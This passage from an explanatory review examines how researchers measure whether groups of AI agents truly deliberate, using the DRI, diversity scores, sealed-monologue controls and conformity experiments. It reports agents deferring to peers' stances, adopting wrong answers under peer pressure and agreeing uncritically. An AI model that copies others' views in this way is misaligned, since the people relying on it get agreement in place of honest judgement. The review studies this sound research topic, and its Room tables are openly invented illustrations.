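Room C scores as high as Room A even though no one in it changes sides, a result few of the other measures allow. The index also detects deference in Room B, but only if the opponents keep their old reasons. If they copy everything, including the reasons, Room B gets the highest score.

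For AI agents, that second kind of deference is a risk. A model that fills in a questionnaire after reading a transcript may adjust all its answers to match what the other agents said. Keeping the answers private removes the social reward for doing so, but not the influence of the transcript in the prompt.

### Measuring diversity separately

Because identical agents score 1, the DRI can't show whether a discussion reconciled different views or whether everyone held the same view from the start. Flechtner therefore calculates diversity from the same questionnaires:

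D = (sum of the distances between all pairs of agents) / (number of pairs)

Each agent's ratings and rankings form one list of standardised numbers, and the distance between two agents is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For example, two agents who differ by 1 on each of 36 items are 6 apart. The distance grows with the number of items, so it is useful mainly for comparing groups that answered the same questionnaire.

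Some evidence suggests that the diversity of initial answers affects what a discussion can achieve. Cambridge Language Sciences' *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes an analysis of human discussions in which groups with more varied initial answers improved more. It reports the same pattern in language models, where debate reinforced the majority when agents started with similar answers. Results on several benchmarks improved when the debate started from a varied pool of answers and agents stated their confidence.

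Distance also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure why agents differ. Random answers would make a group look very diverse. A fall in distance may come from persuasion or deference. A rise may be a good sign, as in Room C, where the two sides end up further apart on considerations because they have worked out what they disagree about.

### Flechtner's comparison with human assemblies

Flechtner combined the DRI, diversity and AQuA, the automatic score built from classifiers, to compare AI groups with people. The 1,980 runs had five agents each and used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, all since superseded. Of the eleven configurations, some used extended reasoning and two combined agents from different model families. The twelve topics came from citizens' assemblies that had used the same questionnaires, so the agents' answers could be compared with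 those of 407 people.

One third of the runs were the survey-only baseline. In another third, agents received a basic prompt to deliberate on the topic. The remaining runs used a "normative" prompt, which also called for respect, reasons, attention to the common good and a shared understanding, and warned against premature consensus.

| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average AQuA score (0 to 4) | 2.939 | 2.980 |
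| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.51 | 18.78 |
| Diversity after discussion | 6.77 | 17.57 |

The AQuA figure for AI groups covers both prompts, and the other figures are for the normative prompt.

**Discourse quality.** The human AQuA scores come from Europolis, a transnational deliberative poll. The human and LLM averages differ by 0.041, only about a tenth of the human standard deviation, so it is reasonable to call them similar. The difference narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.052), and *Can LLMs deliberate?* describes the two groups as statistically indistinguishable. But a non-significant difference does not prove that the groups are equal. To show that, a researcher would have to set a threshold below which a difference is too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

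Flechtner also notes that AI scores varied much less than human scores, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 against 0.431. This may be an artefact of averaging, since each AI score covers a session of ten turns. If the 910 human scores are for single contributions, averaging ten of them would by itself cut the standard deviation to about 0.431/√10 = 0.14.

The DRI gain of 0.029 is the change under the normative prompt compared with the survey-only baseline, and is about 30 per cent of the human gain. With the basic prompt, the gain was smaller and not clearly different from zero. The human gain is a before-and-after change with no baseline subtracted, so the comparison slightly favours people if their answers also drift.

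In Flechtner's results, discussion probably produced a gain across the twelve topics taken together, but a different set of topics might show none. The pooled gain survives Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for running several tests, with a corrected p of 0.015. Its 95 per cent interval, however, runs from -0.004 to 0.076. This interval comes from resampling the topics, so it reflects how much the result might change with a different set. Flechtner also writes that the effect does not survive correction at the topic level. This seems to contradict the pooled result, but it refers to testing each topic separately, which gives no reliable gain for any of them.

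The average also depends heavily on one topic. Agents gained about 0.24 when discussing whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. If that figure uses the same baseline as the average and all topics count equally, the other eleven topics average only about 0.01. Scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that AI deliberation works better on practical questions than on value-laden ones. This is plausible, but it rests on differences between topics that the study can't confirm.

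AI groups started with about a third of the diversity of human groups. The agents' views then moved slightly further apart, whereas people's views moved closer together. Flechtner reads the human pattern as different views combining into a shared understanding, and finds little real disagreement in the AI transcripts, where agents mostly developed different aspects of a position they already shared.

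The setup explains some of this similarity. Flechtner set the temperature to zero, so five copies of one model answering the same questionnaire had little chance to differ at the start and more room to diverge than converge. The groups with mixed model families are a fairer test. They started at about 9.5, roughly half the human figure, and also did not converge. The published comparison has no diversity figure for the survey-only runs, so it doesn't show whether discussion caused the small increase.

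The exact ratio is also uncertain because it is unclear how the answers were scaled. If the scaling gave each item a standard deviation of 1 among the human participants, their average distance could be at most about 11, even on a questionnaire with 60 items. The figure of 18.78 is higher, so the scaling must have used some other reference. If that reference was mainly the AI agents' answers, the items on which the agents barely differed would count heavily and make people look more diverse.

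*Can LLMs deliberate?* presents DelibSim, an open simulation environment for testing AI deliberation with AQuA and the DRI. The paper reports the same number of runs and the same main figures, so it does not independently confirm the results. However, other researchers can use DelibSim to repeat the tests with newer models.

### Giving the agents different views

An obvious response to low diversity is to assign different views to the agents. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 discussions, with two models and three topics. An algorithm sorted each assembly's participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A language model then described each cluster's views, and each agent in a group adopted the views of one cluster. In the Fremantle discussions, for instance, one agent regarded the old timber bridge as irreplaceable heritage and opposed repairing it with steel.

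To check the descriptions, a second model tried to infer from each one which considerations the cluster rated unusually high or low. The researchers accepted a description if the model correctly identified at least three of the five intended considerations and whether each was rated high or low. On average, this took about six attempts.

| Measure | Agents with assigned views | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
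| Diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in DRI | -0.058 (not significant) | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on options | -0.008 (not significant) | +0.104 |

The agents now started further apart than people, but discussion did not improve their DRI. Flechtner interprets this to mean that people adjust their preferences to fit considerations they share, while these agents adjust their considerations to fit their preferences.

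The data support only part of that. Agreement on considerations rose slightly more among people than among the agents, so people did not hold their considerations steady. Unlike the agents, people also came to agree more on the options. This difference does not show that the agents changed their considerations to fit their preferences, because a group can agree on more considerations and keep its rankings for other reasons.

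One such reason is the prompt, which told agents to adopt the assigned viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", so an agent that kept its ranking was following instructions. The personas were also more extreme than a typical group of participants. In the Australian discussion of energy policy, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each supplied one agent, so one unusual participant had as much representation as 14 others.

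### Single models among human participants

Flechtner also draws on *An Emergent Understanding of Human-AI Collaboration in Deliberation* (2025), in which Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri tested 54 language models one at a time. Each model filled in the questionnaires from 24 human deliberations, and the researchers compared its answers with those that 526 participants gave after deliberating. The comparison shows how well a model's reasons and preferences fit the pattern in the human group.

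Models averaged 0.18 and people 0.34, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But the models differed widely. People consistently outperformed 23 of the 54 models, and the other 31 did about as well as people across the cases. Newer models and reasoning models did not reliably do better.

The comparison favours people because they took part in the deliberations, while the models had not seen transcripts. Someone who missed the meetings might also fit the group's final pattern poorly. Comparing the models with people's answers from before the deliberation would help separate a difference in reasoning from the effect of attending. The result is more relevant to whether a model can stand in for an absent participant than to whether models can deliberate.

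### How strong the case against AI groups is

Flechtner concludes that AI deliberation is "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow", meaning that the agents discuss politely and give reasons but do little to integrate different perspectives. Flechtner treats good discourse, diversity and a gain in the DRI as necessary conditions, so a group that fails on any of them doesn't count as deliberating. The evidence shows that a good AQuA score doesn't guarantee diversity or a gain in the DRI. It is less clear that the agents can't integrate different views, since most of them had few differences to integrate.

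The questionnaires may also miss what happened in the discussion. A model might be anchored by its earlier answers, or change one only because the prompt asks for an update. Flechtner accepts that the DRI captures only an outward sign of reasoning, which a model could imitate, but argues that if agents can't produce even the imitation, there is little basis for crediting them with actual reasoning.

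That argument assumes that human groups are the right standard. Part of the human gain may come from learning about the topic, and Niemeyer and colleagues accept that information alone can improve the DRI somewhat. Models already know a lot about most public issues, so they may have less to gain. A small gain is also hard to interpret without the starting score, because a group that starts near 1 has little room to improve.

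The gain also varies among human forums. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* examines 22 cases to find out when reasoning improves. Niemeyer and colleagues found that activities which build trust and shared norms at the start affected the gain most, especially on complex issues. The AI groups had no such preparation, no expert witnesses and no facilitator, so their results apply to one simple way of running a discussion.

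The deliberation was also short. Each agent spoke twice, whereas the Bloomfield Track jury met for four days. More rounds would give agents time to answer objections, but they might also lose more facts, as they did in DelibTrace. Repeating the study with two, five and ten rounds would show which effect is larger.

Mixing models may help on some tasks. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed questions together, which improved the group's judgments more than combining their separate answers did. The benefit carried over to the individual models' later judgments. The study used models from different families throughout and did not set the temperature. It measured the quality of judgments, so it doesn't show whether mixed groups would also gain more on the DRI. *The Deliberative Deficit* doesn't show this either, because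 it reports the DRI gain only for all eleven configurations together.

Most of the evidence on AI agents and the DRI comes from a small group of researchers. Flechtner, Kreia Umbelino and Veri all have links to ZDA, a Swiss centre for research on democracy. ZDA's project page, *Triage against the Machine*, lists as an expected outcome that language models may struggle to match human deliberative reasoning. Stating an expectation in advance is good practice, but it makes replication by researchers with no stake in the index more valuable. Such a study could use a nonzero temperature, personas free to change their minds, and the permutation test, which would show whether a high score reflects more than agents giving the same answers.

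## Experiments that separate reasoning from agreement

Agents 3 and 4 change sides in both Room A and Room B, and none of the measures so far can establish why. A researcher can find out by rerunning the discussion with one element removed. If reasons changed the opponents' minds, they should stay opposed when nobody gives them reasons. Researchers can test a measure of deliberation the same way. Its score should change when agents can no longer exchange reasons and everything else stays the same. If it doesn't, the score reflects something other than the exchange of reasons.

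### Six control conditions

A message from another agent usually contains a stance and some reasons for it, and either can influence the reader. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies to AI agents a related distinction from social psychology, between informational influence, which works through the wish to be right, and normative influence, which works through the wish to avoid conflict or gain acceptance.

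The two distinctions overlap only partly, because an agent that adopts three peers' answer to a mathematics problem without seeing their reasons may still be trying to be right. The number of peers who agree is much weaker evidence when the question is whether to close a street.

Each control below changes what agent 4, an opponent of closure, reads before it reports its stance.

| Control | What agent 4 reads | What may explain a change of stance |
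|---|---|---|
| Asking again | The question, sometimes with its old answer | Unstable answers |
| Sealed monologue | Its own earlier turns | Writing about the question |
| Stances without reasons | Which agents favour closure | The number of peers on each side |
| Reasons without stances | The arguments, but not who supports what | The content of the arguments |
| Irrelevant text | Text on another subject in place of the arguments | A longer prompt |
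| Fixed position | The full discussion and a reminder of its own position | Influence strong enough to overcome the reminder |

Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model changes its answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports that GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers to a set of science questions when the prompt told it to answer again, and 16.7 per cent when the prompt told it to reconsider. A control therefore has to use the same instruction as the discussion it is compared with.

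Separating reasons from stances is harder, because most reasons reveal which side the speaker is on. Batra and colleagues split each peer message into its stated answer and its reasoning. In the street closure example, deleting "so I support closure" from the delivery plan would do little to hide the speaker's stance. A researcher could at least hide how many agents are on each side by merging everyone's reasons into one unsigned list.

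Irrelevant text can be, for example, a neutral sentence repeated to the length of a real message, or sound reasoning about a different problem. The second is a less pure control because an agent may pick up a useful method from it.

Fixing positions mainly tests the measure. If a score stays high when no agent moves, it does not depend on anyone changing their mind.

### Monologues that score as well as debates

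*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of these controls. The researchers gave six language models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them discuss policy questions, such as whether to protect the environment mainly through penalties or through voluntary effort. Each room had six agents, three on each side, who spoke once per round for three rounds and could read the full transcript. Each agent privately chose one of the two positions before the debate and after every round, and the researchers kept these choices out of the discussion.

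The debates look like good deliberation. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 35 rooms of GPT-6-sol agents on three DQI indicators and on reciprocity, which records whether a turn responds to a specific earlier point. Average reciprocity rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third. The average number of distinct reasons each agent had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1.

Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents as monologues, sealed off from one another, for the same number of turns. In a separate comparison, they scored ten ordinary rooms and thirty rooms in which agents restated or argued for their starting position. No agent in those thirty rooms changed sides.

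| Score (range) | Debate | Sealed monologue | Ordinary rooms | Rooms where nobody moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.84 | undefined | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The monologues scored at least as well as the debates on all three DQI indicators, so a good score isn't evidence that agents listened to one another. Each turn was limited to a few sentences, and agents in a debate used some of theirs to answer others, so the monologues' small advantage on justification doesn't mean that agents reason better alone.

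Reciprocity is the only score here that measures interaction, and it is undefined for a monologue because there is nobody to answer. A researcher could still test it in a similar way by splicing turns from six separate monologues into one transcript and giving it to the judges. If the judges gave high reciprocity scores to agents that had never read one another, they would be responding to the shared topic.

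The rooms where nobody moved are harder to interpret. On some theories, people who stay divided can still deliberate well, as in Room C, so a high score for these rooms isn't in itself a flaw. The large gap in respect may arise simply because agents who stay divided always have an opponent to acknowledge. But these agents held their positions because of how the researchers had set up the room, and a reader can't tell that from the scores.

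### Where the agents ended up

Discussion had little effect on the final balance of opinion either. On housing support, for example, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol agents ended on one side after a debate and 5.55 after monologues. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 per cent of agents changed sides in the debates and 39 to 44 per cent in the monologues.

In five of the six models, the 90 per cent interval for the average difference lay within half an agent of zero. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.68 agents. The data rule out a large difference in the other five models, whereas Flechtner's comparison of AQuA scores found no large difference but did not rule one out.

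Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over questions, so Jang and colleagues also compared individual rooms. For GPT-6-sol, a debate differed from its monologue by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Most of this excess came from the question about penalties and voluntary effort, where it was 1.20 agents.

That question was the only one on which the GPT-6-sol personas were fairly evenly divided in the initial survey. On the others, more than 65 per cent had chosen the same side, and balanced rooms usually moved towards that side with or without discussion. If nearly all the agents end up on one side when left alone, peers can have little additional effect. The results therefore show that opinions can shift without peers, but they are weaker evidence that peers make no difference when agents don't already lean strongly to one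 side.

Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who had taken a side, the share in favour of finishing them went from 59.3 per cent before the final session to 59.2 per cent after it. Agents built from respondents' records moved by up to 18 percentage points during their debates. For every model, the final result of the debates was within nine points of that of the monologues.

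### Restated positions and labelled arguments

Adding one line to the first speaking prompt to remind agents which side they had chosen in the survey prevented most later changes of side. The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from between 40 and 49 per cent to between 1 and 15 per cent for the other five models.

The effect seems to depend on what the agents then write. In a further test, GPT-6-sol agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none changed sides. When Jang and colleagues hid an agent's own turns from it before the private survey, 47 per cent changed sides. Hiding the turns of a peer on the same side had no effect. The agents may have been keeping their answers consistent with their earlier statements, or they may have read the assigned position as an instruction. In either case, an agent may defend its assigned side to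 the end without having found the objections weak.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether it matters who makes an argument. They showed 498 agents from the nuclear case the same argument against their current position under four labels. With GPT-6-sol, 92.6 per cent switched when the label attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, 74.5 per cent when it gave no source, 33.5 per cent when it named an expert as the source and 18.1 per cent when it named another participant. In every model, the argument persuaded fewer agents when attributed to another participant than when given no source.

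The wording was identical, so the content alone can't explain these differences. The label for the agent's own turn is a special case, because an agent that sees itself arguing for the other side may infer that it has already changed its mind. Trusting an expert more than a stranger would also make sense. But agents from all six models trusted an expert less than an anonymous text, which is harder to justify.

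### How much the raters' disagreement matters

The scores in these comparisons are not very reliable. The table gives weighted kappa between the two LLM judges on all 630 debate turns, and between two of the researchers on a sample of 105.

| Score | Two LLM judges | Two human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Common good | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Respect | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocity | 0.71 | 0.28 |

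GPT-6-sol rated the justification in its own debates 2.75 out of 3, while the two outside judges rated it 1.95, so Jang and colleagues left GPT-6-sol's ratings out of the main results.

Kappas this low make the justification score of a single turn unreliable, but an average over hundreds of turns is steadier. If each rating had an independent random error of 0.7 points, the average over 630 turns would typically be off by 0.7/√630, or about 0.03. The real uncertainty is larger because turns in the same room resemble each other, but random error is still unlikely to explain a gap of 0.20.

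A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain the gap either, since each judge scored both conditions. Claude scored the monologues 0.20 higher than the debates, and Gemini scored them 0.21 higher. Both judges could still be biased toward a monologue's uninterrupted argument. The human annotators scored only debate turns, so their ratings can't rule this out.

Two people reading the same turns gave average justification scores of 1.36 and 2.39, so it would be rash to conclude that monologues contain better justifications. A safer conclusion is that these ratings can't show that a discussion took place. The result for respect is firmer, because both pairs of raters agreed fairly well and the two conditions scored almost the same.

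### Three attempts to divide up the changes

Three other studies from 2026 examine how much of the change in agents' answers comes from being asked again, from peers' stances, and from peers' reasons.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates reasoning from agreement most directly. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each agent then re-answered 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, under three parallel conditions: with no peer information, with peers' answers, and with peers' answers and reasoning. This produced 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

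| Pattern | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its answer with no peer information | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| It holds when alone but adopts a peer's answer after seeing stances | 960 | 18.5% |
| It holds in both those conditions but adopts a peer's answer after seeing reasons too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| It never changes | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Many of the answer changes that a flip rate would count as influence therefore happen without any peers. But the exact shares depend on the order of the categories. If an agent changes its answer both when alone and after seeing its peers' stances, the breakdown puts the case in the first row, even if the stances would have been enough to change the answer.

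Chance can also put cases in the wrong row. On another test, GPQA-Diamond, two identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers 22.4 per cent of the time, so an agent that kept its answer once might not keep it again. Repeating each condition several times would give a better estimate.

In the third row's cases, peers' reasons moved 146 agents from a wrong answer to the right one and 166 from the right answer to a wrong one. Peers' stances corrected 349 agents and misled 295. But more than two thirds of the agents that yielded to stances had started with a wrong answer, so the remaining agents had more right answers to lose. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stances are a better guide than reasons.

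Sharing reasons did not make the group's decisions more accurate. Majority votes were right on 77.35 per cent of all 4,900 questions both after agents reconsidered separately and after they read one another's reasoning. The discussion used 57 per cent more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

Another experiment tested which features of a reason influence agents. It used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. In each case, GPT-4o and two other models each saw a message from one peer defending a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models adopted that answer.

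| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that does not address the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Compared with a bare claim, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the answer and DeepSeek less likely. Reasoning about the question persuaded more agents in all three models. So the content of a message matters, although length may explain part of the longer messages' effect. Because all the reasons were wrong, the results don't show whether agents can tell good reasons from merely relevant ones. A version with sound arguments for the right answer would show this.

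Bertalanič and Fortuna compared accuracy and agreement instead of dividing up individual changes. Their teams of ten copies of a small model revised their answers in one of three ways: after reading peers' reasoning, after reading reasoning about unrelated problems, or alone. With Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics, the results after three rounds were:

| What the agents read | Agents giving the most common answer | Majority answers that were correct |
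|---|---|---|
| Peers' reasoning | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Reasoning about unrelated problems | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| No peer text | 73.0% | 61.0% |

Here discussion produced more agreement and fewer correct answers. Across three models and two tests, discussion was never more accurate than having agents revise their answers separately. Unlike agents using the other two models, Ministral-3-8B agents agreed less after discussion than after revising alone, so seeing peers' reasoning doesn't always increase agreement.

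The design may understate the effect of peers' reasons. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each rationale to 140 tokens before passing it on, although agents could write up to 350 on the mathematics problems and 1,024 on the others. Some agents may therefore have read the start of an argument without its decisive step. The finding that agents abandoned up to 70 per cent of right answers after exposure to peers also needs a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how often agents working alone did so.

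Results were very different for opinion questions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied groups of two and three agents discussing 50 questions from international surveys. Qian prompted the agents to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction on tone. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with a peer's message in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies when prompted to be friendly and 9.5 to 19.3 per cent when prompted to be hostile. Yet their first and last answers were the same in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

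Agents that agree from the start have little reason to change their option, which could explain much of this stability. Qian therefore secretly instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. The agents that received these opposing replies changed their option in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent when the same debates continued without the instruction.

Qian isolated the effect of an argument by replacing a peer's message with neutral filler of about the same length. Two open-weight models then rated how far they endorsed their own earlier statement, from 1 to 7. When both sides were disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the real argument. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. The argument reduced Qwen's support for its earlier wording without usually changing its choice, so a flip rate would not have shown the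 effect.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict one another on how often agents change their positions. About half of the agents in many of Jang and colleagues' debates changed sides, and GPT-4o agents changed half of their answers after reading peers' reasoning, but Qian's agents hardly ever changed their positions.

Much of the difference probably comes from whether agents can see their own earlier answers. Qian's agents read everyone's initial answers, including their own. Qwen3.8-27B assigned its chosen option an average probability of 45.9 per cent when it saw only the question, and 93.0 per cent just before its first turn, when its own answer was in the prompt. Jang and colleagues kept the survey answers out of the discussion. When they restated those answers, the agents' positions nearly stopped moving.

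How often agents change their answers without seeing their peers' stances also depends on the model. On disputed questions from MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers when asked to reconsider alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. Qwen3-Plus changed 47.8 per cent after seeing peers' stances, so subtracting the solo rate from this one would give peers a negative effect. Peers may have led some agents to keep their answers and others to change them, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* compares the conditions case by case.

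There is also evidence that discussion can help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from a theoretical baseline in which agents mix one another's answers without favouring the right one. If Q is the share of support for the right answer, its expected value then stays the same from one round to the next:

E[Qₜ₊₁ | the discussion so far] = Qₜ

A persistent rise in Q would mean that agents were doing more than copying. Zhao and colleagues found no such rise with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain over the initial vote with Qwen3-4B. They also report better results when agents held a discussion before the final step than when the same step was applied directly to their initial answers. That comparison does not show whether agents would have gained as much by revising their answers independently.

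The size of the gain also depends on the subject. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8 per cent across eight tests, against 71.6 per cent for a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of the lead came from 60 questions on moral topics, where debate scored 50 per cent and voting 30. Without them, the lead falls from 3.2 percentage points to 0.8.

### Reasoning without an audience

Agents in a sealed monologue can still reason. They write arguments, reread them and may find them convincing. In Jang and colleagues' study, 39 to 44 per cent of agents changed sides after a monologue, while asking the agents again without one changed between 5 and 30 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Writing about the question therefore changed some agents' answers, but the study does not separate persuasion by their own reasons from other effects, such as the growing length of the prompt.

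Suppose agent 3 in the street debate never hears the others but thinks of morning deliveries by itself. This is plausible because a language model has probably read about many towns with such a rule. The agent drops its objection for a good reason, yet a comparison with the full discussion would show no effect of peers. A researcher could correctly conclude that agent 3 didn't need the others, but not that it hadn't reasoned.

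The favourable reading is less certain because rooms of GPT-6-sol agents reached similar final positions on six of seven questions, whether all, half or none of the agents had started on a given side. Agents might converge because they weigh the same reasons in the same way, or because they return to the model's default opinion in every discussion. A researcher could test this by replacing an agent's earlier turns with text it wrote on an unrelated subject. If the agent still changed sides, its earlier arguments about the question would not have caused the change.

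The objection matters when the claim is that a group deliberated, because deliberation is an exchange among agents. Someone who only wants a well-reasoned answer may not care whether one agent or six produced it.

The objection is much weaker when agents know different things. In a hidden profile, an agent can't learn a fact that only another agent holds by reflecting alone, so success requires communication. Qian reaches a similar conclusion and recommends giving agents different information or tools instead of relying on different models to disagree. Peers can also affect what agents mention without changing the conclusions they reach. Wan and colleagues found that discussion removed far more facts than sealed monologues did.

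### The controls in Rooms A and B

Suppose a researcher runs each control 50 times for Rooms A and B, giving 100 opponents of closure per condition. The invented figures show how many of them change sides.

| Condition | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again without discussion | 4 | 4 |
| Sealed monologue | 10 | 6 |
| Stances without reasons | 12 | 55 |
| Stances with irrelevant text | 12 | 57 |
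| Reasons without stances | 52 | 8 |
| Full discussion | 60 | 58 |

The full discussions move almost the same number of opponents in both rooms. In Room A, most of them stay opposed until they read the arguments, and they respond to those arguments even without knowing who supports closure. In Room B, knowing the others' stances moves nearly as many opponents as the full discussion does. The difference of three could easily be due to chance, since the standard error is about seven.

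Holding agents' positions fixed would test whether the scores depend on agents changing position. If reminding Room A's opponents which side they were on kept them from doing so, the engagement score would fall to zero, but the DQI might hardly change.

The researcher can also remove one argument at a time. If deleting only the delivery plan from agent 1's arguments in Room A cut the number of changes from 60 to 15, the plan would account for most of the changes. If the number stayed near 60, the opponents might have been deferring.

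These results describe how such agents tend to behave over many runs, but they can't establish why agent 4 changed sides in one particular discussion. Even in Room A, 12 of the 100 opponents changed sides after seeing only stances, and the table doesn't show which of the 60 who changed in the full discussion would also have changed after seeing stances alone.
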